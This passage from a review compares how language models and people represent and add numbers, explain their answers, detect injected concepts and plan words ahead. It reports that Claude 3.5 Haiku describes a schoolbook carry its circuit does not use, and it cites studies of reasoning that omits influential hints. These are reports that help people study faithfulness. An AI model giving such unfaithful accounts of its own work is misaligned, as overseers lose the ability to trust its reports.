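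This is good evidence that Qwen uses magnitude, but not that it needs a logarithmic scale. Numbers are unevenly spaced along the direction the researchers found, but they did not test whether changing the spacing would change the model's answers. Their main tests also used pairs of numbers at least 10 apart with different first digits, which leaves out the close pairs that people find hardest.

A much smaller model shows why a probe can find the wrong direction. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a one-layer network to report the largest number it had seen so far. The network used one part of each number's representation to compare sizes and another to identify the exact number. Swapping the second part changed which number the network reported in 92% of cases but rarely affected the comparison. A probe predicted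 the numbers' values almost perfectly, but its direction was about 78 degrees away from the one the network used to compare them.

### Why brains and models might both compress numbers

Efficient coding is the idea that a system with limited precision should represent common inputs more precisely than rare ones. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007) explains that if a brain works this way, researchers could predict its representations from the statistics of its surroundings. The same reasoning would apply to a language model, with text as its surroundings.

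Wu and colleagues work through the case of number. Suppose that a system places each number n at a position φ(n) on a line of fixed length and reads every position with the same amount of error. The slope φ′(n) is the amount of the line it gives to numbers near n, and p(n) is how often n occurs. If the system benefits most from telling common numbers apart, it should maximise

Σ p(n) · log φ′(n)

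while keeping the total length of the line fixed. The solution is to make φ′(n) proportional to p(n), so a number that occurs ten times as often gets ten times as much room. If frequency falls as 1/n, the positions follow log n.

Number frequencies in text are close to this pattern. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in web documents and found that their frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. He considers this close enough to 1/n to produce approximately logarithmic spacing. With an exponent of 0.77, however, the formula predicts positions that follow n^0.23, which would make each tenfold step about 1.7 times as long as the one before. The models' steps were nearly equal, so they compressed numbers more than the formula predicts.

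Cacioli tested 26 nouns with frequencies similar to those of the numbers, and the models arranged them by meaning. This suggests that frequency alone does not produce a number line for every kind of word.

Variability also counts against a close match with people, even if the average spacing between numbers is similar. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) measured how much the representation of each number varied with its context. This spread should grow with the number under scalar variability, and stay the same on a logarithmic line with constant error. In the models it shrank as the numbers grew. The spread was strongly correlated with frequency, perhaps because small numbers appear in more varied contexts.

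Efficient coding could explain why brains and models both compress numbers without either having copied the other. But models learn from text that people wrote, and people may mention small numbers often partly because they find them easier to think about. The evidence about frequency is only correlational. To test the explanation, researchers would have to train models on text with different number frequencies and see whether the spacing changed. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) retrained models on altered text, but it removed links between numbers and their contexts rather than changing how often each number occurred. It also studied repeating patterns in the number representations, not logarithmic spacing.

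## Adding two numbers

A rough estimate can place 36 + 59 in the nineties, but it can't distinguish 95 from 94 or 96. Schoolchildren learn to get the exact answer by carrying digits. The circuits researchers have found in large language models reach the same answer in other ways.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature in the graph responded to, they recorded its activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

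The graph splits into two paths. On the first, features for the approximate size of the numbers activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates another for sums near 92. On the second, features for the last digits activate a lookup feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. That lookup feature activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two results favour 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

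The rough path can be a few units off and the answer will still be right, since any estimate from 91 to 99 would lead to 95. It also needs no separate carry. The schoolbook method has to carry the 1 because the tens column contains only 3 and 5, but the rough estimate uses the whole numbers, so it already includes the units. Yet when asked how it got the answer, Haiku describes the schoolbook method, including the carried 1.

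The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, and the feature helps to predict the final 5 in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Researchers do not yet know how the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition.

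Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". Other features, which respond to the type of expression, seem to direct the 9 into a multiplication, and the model outputs 27.

### Numbers on several clocks

Other researchers have studied addition in open models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a model's internal activity at a number a roughly follows the formula

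helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

where the list contains one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C places these nine values in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine together give the position of a hand on a clock face with T hours. The hand on the two-hour clock shows whether a is odd or even, and the hand on the ten-hour clock shows its last digit. Researchers call these repeating components Fourier features. The first entry, a itself, grows steadily and stretches the circles into a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

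Adding on a clock means adding angles. On the ten-hour clock, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Their total is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the hundred-hour clock, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. Their total is 342 degrees, the position of 95.

In principle, the hundred-hour clock would be enough for this sum, but its hours are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The hours on the ten-hour clock are 36 degrees apart and much harder to confuse. A model that reads both can get the approximate size from the hundred-hour clock and the last digit from the ten-hour clock, much as Haiku does with its two paths. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested how well GPT-J would do if it only added positions along a line. Even with a line that fitted the model's numbers almost perfectly, this method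 got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

Activation patching supports the idea that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix. The researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then pasted in the activity for the right one, which raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 points. Pasting in only the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

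The account has a gap at its most important step, because the researchers could not isolate how the MLP layers turn two helices into one. They suspect that the layers use identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

but they did not find this calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, which was the most accurate of the three at 98%. That model may use additional methods.

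### The Clock and the Pizza

The Clock algorithm first came from much smaller networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, as hours do. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that some of these networks used the Clock and others used a rival algorithm, the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, set out the two formulas side by side:

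Clock: [cos θ(a + b), sin θ(a + b)]

Pizza: [cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb]

Here θ is the angle the hand turns for each step of 1. The Clock turns one hand by both amounts, which requires multiplication. The Pizza adds the two hands as arrows, which is easier for a network. For 6 and 9 on the ten-hour clock, the combined arrow points to 270 degrees, halfway between the two hands. Doubling this gives 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, so the answer is again 5.

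The Pizza's weakness is that the length of the combined arrow depends on how far apart the hands are. The hands for 1 and 6 point in opposite directions and cancel out, so the network would need another clock to find the answer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied whole groups of neurons together and found the same disc-shaped layout in both kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each. They conclude that both kinds implement the same algorithm, even though the two formulas look like clearly different algorithms with the same output. They also conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in such networks.

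The 2025 paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reaches a similar conclusion at a more abstract level. It describes both networks as approximately applying the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can identify a number. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5.

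These results weaken the claim that GPT-J uses the Clock in particular. There is good evidence that it builds a helix for the sum, but a Pizza-like step could also build one. The difference matters little for a comparison with people, since no one has proposed that people add by either formula.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a seemingly conflicting account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than using a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums.

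The researchers first looked for the circuit that handles arithmetic in Llama3-8B. To test it, they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over many problems. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 means every component has its average activity and 1 means the whole model is intact. Within the circuit's later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for good performance.

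Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a particular last digit. Together the neurons pick out 158, though none does so alone. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

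The 91% figure is less complete than it sounds, because the researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons and counted a neuron as a match if a little over 60% of the relevant problems overlapped. Switching neurons off gives better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero.

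Much of the disagreement between this account and the helix account is about level of detail. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, but it also detects one position on the ten-hour clock. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are part of the mechanism but argue that they are not all of it.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places around it. When the researchers moved the relevant activity from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

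The same 28 neurons in one layer contributed to sums of numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They formed groups that each calculated the sum on a clock with a different period. This looks like a collection of rules when neurons are examined one at a time, but the groups perform an orderly calculation that the model reuses for several tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes a similar point, that each parallel calculation is ambiguous alone but together they determine the answer.

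The two accounts are therefore largely compatible, but neither is complete. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signals ten times as strong as usual to control the answers through the clocks, which suggests that the model also uses other information. The helix also works less well outside addition. For whole-number division by 5, a general-purpose summary of GPT-J's activity with the same number of dimensions preserved more of what the model used than the helix did.

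### How people add in their heads

Adults have several ways of adding, and the same person may use different ones for different problems. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (Cragg, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three. In retrieval, people remember the answer as a fact. In counting, they start from one number and count up by the other. In decomposition, they break the problem into easier ones, for example by solving 5 + 7 by adding 5 + 5 and then 2.

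For larger numbers, people can also round and then correct the result. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, give the example of 48 + 25, which becomes 50 + 25 = 75, minus 2. Applied to 36 + 59, the main methods would look like this:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Counting | 59, 60, 61 and so on, for 36 steps |
| Decomposition | 59 + 1 = 60, then 60 + 35 = 95 |
| Rounding and correcting | 36 + 60 = 96, then 96 − 1 = 95 |
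| Schoolbook columns | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |

The table has no row for retrieval because few people have memorised the answer to 36 + 59, but most of the other methods depend on retrieval. For example, a person who adds in columns still has to remember that 6 + 9 is 15.

These methods put different demands on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. When counting, people must track both the total and the number of steps, so counting tends to suffer most when adults do a second task at the same time. Cragg and colleagues had children and adults add using assigned methods while watching for a pattern in a sequence. They found that both groups used working memory with every method, including retrieval.

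The way people write numbers also affects how they add them. Neth and Payne asked 21 students to add lists of single digits in their heads. Lists were easier when the running total landed on a round number, as in 6, 4, 2, 7, 1, which reaches 10 and then 20. When the students could see two digits at once, they tended to choose an order that made use of round numbers. Earlier research on expert users of the Chinese abacus gives a clearer example, since their errors in mental arithmetic matched misplaced beads on an imagined abacus.

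### The carry effect

People are slower and make more mistakes when a sum requires a carry. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, report that this effect is partly all or nothing and partly graded. The simplest explanation, that carrying is an extra step, accounts only for the all-or-nothing part. People find 24 + 37 easier than 17 + 39, although both need a carry and the second total is slightly smaller. The units add up to 11 in the first problem and 16 in the second.

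Klein and colleagues gave 17 men in a brain scanner 96 addition problems and asked them to choose between two possible answers to each. They excluded one participant who made too many errors. Response times rose by about 44 milliseconds for each increase of one in the sum of the units digits. Whether the problem needed a carry did not significantly improve the prediction of response times once the analysis included this sum.

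This does not rule out an extra step, because the need for a carry and the size of the unit sum were closely related, with a correlation of 0.86. The brain scans suggested that both matter. The need for a carry was associated with activity in left-hemisphere language areas and the basal ganglia, which may reflect the use of a learned procedure. Larger unit sums were associated with activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a region involved in processing magnitude. The scans are weaker evidence than the response times because the researchers used a lenient statistical threshold.

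### A graded carry in Qwen3-4B

Some language models have to anticipate carries when they add, which people rarely need to do. Qwen3-4B, for example, reads and writes numbers one digit at a time from left to right, so to get the first digit of a sum right, it must account for any carry from columns it has not yet written.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the model does this with a continuous quantity, the carry potential. For the column at position p, counted from the left, it is

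Φₚ = rₚ₊₁/10 + rₚ₊₂/100 + rₚ₊₃/1000 + …

where each r is the sum of the digits in one column further to the right, before any carry. The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry makes 6, the first digit of 651.

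If the model estimates this quantity with some random error, it should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues express the chance of an error as

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the typical size of the random error, and Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed error is more than x standard deviations above its mean. The first term covers carries that are too small and the second covers carries that are too large.

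The researchers tested the formula on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The error rate was high near whole numbers and low halfway between them. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation, with a noise level σ of about 0.05. At that level, a potential of 1.51 almost never causes an error, while 1.98 causes one about a third of the time. σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed similar curves.

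Other tests also suggested that the model had most trouble with the carry. In a sample of errors from one digit position, 93% were off by exactly 1. The researchers then trained two probes, one to read the column sum and one to read the carry potential, and used them to correct the model's answers. With both probes, 86.7% of digits were right. Supplying the true column sum raised this to 90.5%, while supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%.

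Wen and colleagues found some causal evidence by steering the model. When they pushed the activity in the last layer towards a higher or lower carry, the digit changed accordingly. In the examples they describe, a smaller push was enough when the carry potential was close to a whole number. However, they did not trace the circuit that calculates the potential. A probe could also read the whole-number carry more accurately than the continuous potential, so the model may represent both.

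People and Qwen both seem to have a graded carry, but the two gradients have different shapes. For two-digit sums, the carry potential is the sum of the units divided by 10, so it is 1.1 for 24 + 37 and 1.6 for 17 + 39. According to the error curve, Qwen should make more errors on 24 + 37 because 1.1 is closer to a whole number, but people find 17 + 39 harder.

This comparison stretches the formula, because Wen and colleagues fitted it to much longer sums and it works less well for the first and last digits. It also compares a model's errors with people's response times. Klein and colleagues assumed that difficulty increases steadily, so a better test would be to look for a peak in human errors when the units add to about 10. If there is no such peak, the two graded carries are only superficially alike.

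### Which human method comes closest

Haiku's method most resembles two things that people do separately. Its lookup for 6 and 9 is like recalling a memorised fact, and its path to "near 92" is like estimating. The lookup is the closer match, because both people and the model use the last digits to get a 5, and the journal experiment showed that Haiku's answer depends on this step.

No method in the table clearly matches the way Haiku combines the two results. Rounding also starts from an approximate answer, but a person who works out 36 + 60 knows exactly how far off the result is and then corrects it. Haiku makes only a vague estimate, and a parallel path computes the last digit without using that estimate.

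The schoolbook method describes these models poorly. If GPT-J carried digits, failing to carry should produce answers that are 10 too low. Such answers made up 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers, and another 27.9% were 10 too high. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the answers that were 10 too low did not come disproportionately from sums that needed a carry. More likely, neurons that read the ten-hour clock promote every number with the right last digit, including those 10 above and below the answer.

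Klein and colleagues found something similar in people, who had more trouble rejecting a wrong answer that was off by 10 than one that was off by 2. Someone who checks the last digit first would show this pattern whether they estimated the rest or worked in columns from the right. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that people and language models use the same algorithm.

The way numbers are split into tokens may partly explain why these models don't add by the schoolbook method. GPT-J and the Llama models process a number such as 36 as a single token, not as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process single digits might work differently. Transformers can also learn an explicit carry under the right conditions, as *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) shows with a small model trained on multiplication. Large models can also write out column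 addition step by step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies this case by changing the carry in the written steps.

Adults often add in their heads without the carrying taught in school, so a model's method isn't inhuman just because it doesn't carry. A fairer comparison would be with a person who has no time to calculate and must combine a rough idea of the total with the last digit. Psychologists could test whether people do this by asking them to choose quickly among answers that are wrong in size, in the last digit, or in both.

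## Explaining how an answer was reached

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, although its circuit works differently. The explanation is plausible, meaning a reader would find it convincing, but it is not faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning.

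A description can also be accurate by luck. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating something it learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore adds a requirement called grounding, which means that the description must depend causally on the state it describes, so that it would change if the state did.

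Researchers can rarely observe the whole process behind an answer, so they usually test faithfulness indirectly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps other models predict what it will do on related questions. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations could also mislead. One model explained its decision in a dilemma about a vehicle and pedestrians, then contradicted the explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. This test would not expose the error in Haiku's explanation, because someone who believed that Haiku carries digits would still correctly predict that it answers 47 to 28 + 19.

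### Why Haiku described a carry

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a one-word answer and then for its method. They drew a new attribution graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the different wording had not led the model to use the schoolbook method.

They attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, many of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps led to the right number. Neither kind of learning requires the explanation to match the steps. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores whether further training could make them match, on the hypothesis that a model can learn to describe its own workings better than other models can describe them.

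Haiku's explanation was partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, 5. The graph shows no carry and no separate sum of the tens, although these steps could be missing from the graph even if the model performs them.

### What people can report

People also give confident but wrong explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later named a detergent. Memorising pairs like this roughly doubled the chance of a related answer, in this case Tide, but students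 tended to give other reasons, such as that Tide was the best-known brand.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain how they reached an answer by drawing on general beliefs about what causes what. Outsiders who had only heard about the situation gave similar reasons. On this view, a person's explanation can arise much as Haiku's does, by repeating a familiar account of how such things usually happen.

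Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that a report's reliability depends on how the person produced it. In their model, people who think aloud put into words what they are attending to in short-term memory. Reports should be most reliable when people name intermediate results as they work, and less reliable when they look back later or speculate about causes. The shoppers had to identify a cause they had probably never attended to. Someone adding 36 and 59 in columns has to keep the carried 1 in mind, so they can report it. But they may have nothing to report about how they remembered that 6 + 9 is 15.

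Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, found that different instructions changed which strategies adults reported using even for simple arithmetic problems, including how often they said they had remembered the answer. It is therefore risky to compare the share of people who report each strategy across studies. The reports may still have been accurate, because instructions can also change how people solve a problem.

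Other results suggest that these reports contain real information. In *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects*, people's ratings of their own strategies predicted their performance in addition and multiplication better than objective features of the problems did. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes experiments in which people judged whether sums such as 7 + 4 = 12 were correct. When they had to do a second task or keep their speech system busy, fewer reported counting and more reported remembering the answer. Counting depends heavily on working memory, so we would expect this shift if people were describing a real change in strategy. The reports were similar whether the researchers asked after every problem or only at the end.

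People therefore seem able to report some steps of a calculation, especially those that pass through short-term memory. Haiku had no written steps to consult when it explained its one-word answer, unlike a model that writes out its working.

### Carrying on the page

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton compared written carries with internal ones in three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved at successive stages of training. The first had learned to imitate example answers. The second had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and the final version had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

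Dalton trained probes on the first and final versions to predict whether a column would receive a carry. At the end of the question, the probes averaged 71% accuracy on the first version and 74% on the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, they did little or no better than that baseline.

To test whether the models used this information, Dalton took pairs of sums with opposite carries and swapped the part of the activity that seemed to hold the carry. A successful swap would change only one digit of the answer. This happened in 1.6% of 64 pairs for the first version and 12.5% for the final one. A simpler patch, which replaced all the activity in one late layer at eight tokens, never produced the predicted answer. Olmo may still represent the carry across more layers or tokens than the swaps covered, but these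 experiments give little reason to think that it adds in columns internally.

Interfering with the written carries had a much larger effect. While the final version worked through four-digit sums, Dalton blocked its attention to two written statements, one that produced a carry and one that used it, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. Hiding two random statements reduced accuracy only to 78.6%. Hiding just the statement that used the carry was not much more disruptive than hiding a random one, probably because the model could recover the carry from the statement before it.

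Mistakes in the written working also carried over into the answers. Dalton took ten problems that the first and final versions could each solve without any working, and gave both versions working that ended in a wrong answer. The first version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times.

The evidence is mixed on whether written carries became more important with later training. When Dalton kept the rest of the text fixed, hiding a carry changed the predictions of the two later versions more than those of the first. But when the models wrote their own continuations, hiding both carry statements also cut the first version's accuracy from 92.9% to 57.1%. Dalton did not establish a difference between the first and final versions on this test.

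A written carry helps a person in a similar way, by replacing a result they would otherwise hold in working memory. If someone covered the carried 1, the person would have to remember it or work it out again. In both cases the written step helps produce the answer. Haiku's explanation could not have done so, because it came after the answer.

Olmo also differs from most people, who would struggle to add four-digit numbers in their heads. On 100 sums of two-digit or four-digit numbers, its first and final versions were right 99% and 98% of the time without written working. When Dalton interrupted the written working partway through, the models often couldn't give a total that they could have given at the start.

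Column addition produces the units digit first, so writing the answer from right to left should be easier for anyone who uses that method. Instead, the final version's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% when it wrote answers this way, although the two conditions used different sums and models rarely see numbers written backwards.

A model's written reasoning can also omit something that affected its answer. Dalton cites earlier studies in which models changed their answers because of a hint but did not mention the hint in their reasoning.

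### Detecting an inserted concept

Some researchers have tested whether models can report anything about their internal states, starting with a simpler task than explaining a sum. They add a concept to a model's activity and ask the model whether it detects one, so they can check its report against what they added.

Lindsey created patterns for 50 random words by recording a model's activity when it was about to discuss each word and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought", added one of the patterns to the residual stream, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about. A model succeeded only if it reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. The patterns did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions,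 so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the successes.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had influenced its words without leading to a correct report, much as the word pairs influenced the students who named Tide.

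In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used 150 concepts and a model that also processes images.

| Study | Model | Detected an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Not separated | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
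| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 0.3% of 972 |

The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent answers. Qwen was also suggestible. With a concept injected at one of the better settings, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It detected injections at that layer more often than that, so suggestibility does not explain the whole effect.

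To explain an earlier answer, a model would need to access its activity from earlier in the conversation. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested this by injecting concepts into the stored activity from earlier text. When the prompt explained how a model might access this activity, the model reported the injection in 39.9% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%.

Models often misidentify the injected concept. Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times in Lederman and Mahowald's main experiment, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model detects that something is unusual and then makes up the content, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Gemma may do better, because it named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when the injected pattern steered what it wrote.

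In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether even correct detection of an injected thought amounts to introspection. They wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept, without altering its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, the models could not reliably tell an altered prompt from a real injection. They may therefore be detecting anything unusual, whether in the text or in their own activity. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

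They also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well as the models, so success on these tasks does not require access to internal states.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the process in Gemma-3-27B. Soon after the injection, a varied group of features responds to the disturbance. These suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, which fits the gap between detection and naming in the other experiments.

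The model lacked this circuit before its later training, when it claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Some of that training may also hide the ability, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

The circuit works somewhat like an alarm that responds to many kinds of disturbance. Such an alarm can correctly signal that something has changed without containing any information about the steps that led to an answer. Haiku would have needed that information to explain how it reached 95.

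## Planning words before they are written or spoken

In the addition experiments, Haiku only had to produce one number. A line of verse takes many words, and the early ones limit how the line can end. A language model can't go back to change what it has written, so it could reach the end of a line where no rhyme fits. A writer who picks the last word early can choose the other words to lead up to it.

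*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. In forward planning, a model internally represents a later word, and this representation causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the later one. For example, a model might continue "The capital of Texas" with "is" and then "Austin". If it already represents Austin at the word "Texas", and this representation causes it to write "Austin" later, it is planning forward. It is not planning backward, because it would write "is" whatever the capital was.

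Without planning, a model would improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only when it needs one. Being able to predict a later word from a model's activity doesn't show that the model planned it. If a model is listing the even numbers, a probe that reads its activity at 2 could predict that it will soon write 8, but the model can reach 8 without planning by adding 2 each time.

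### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using an attribution graph, the researchers traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with rhyme and meaning combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

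To test whether these features controlled the ending, the researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Haiku normally ended the next line with "night", but with the "green" feature added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The added feature overrode the rhyme, but the earlier words in the line suit the new ending.

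The rabbit features also affected the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku called the hunger "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. This couplet therefore meets both conditions. It is less clear how often Haiku plans this way, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned ahead.

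Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same couplet to test Claude Opus 4.6 by editing descriptions of its activity. The description for the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used the edited description to steer the model at that token alone. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit did not always give the model a coherent new plan.

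### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Hanna and Ameisen tested planning over a much shorter distance. They gave unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

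In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote an article. Switching off the features for the coming noun made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making these features five times as strong often corrected the error, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because "a" is the default.

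The "accountant" features seem to raise the score of "an" through other features rather than directly, because the interventions had much weaker effects when the researchers held the model's other features fixed. A second task makes it less likely that the model stores "an accountant" as a single phrase. In this task, the model reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 left, and must choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning features there, and a model is unlikely to store "is 1" as a phrase. The smaller models could work out the number but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

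In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions that lead to one of two nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", and measured the average difference in activity at the end of the question. Adding this difference shifted the answers from one noun to the other. It also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the right direction in all 23 models. Shifting the choice in the right direction is a weaker requirement than always choosing the right article, which may be why even the smallest models met it.

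### Couplets in open models

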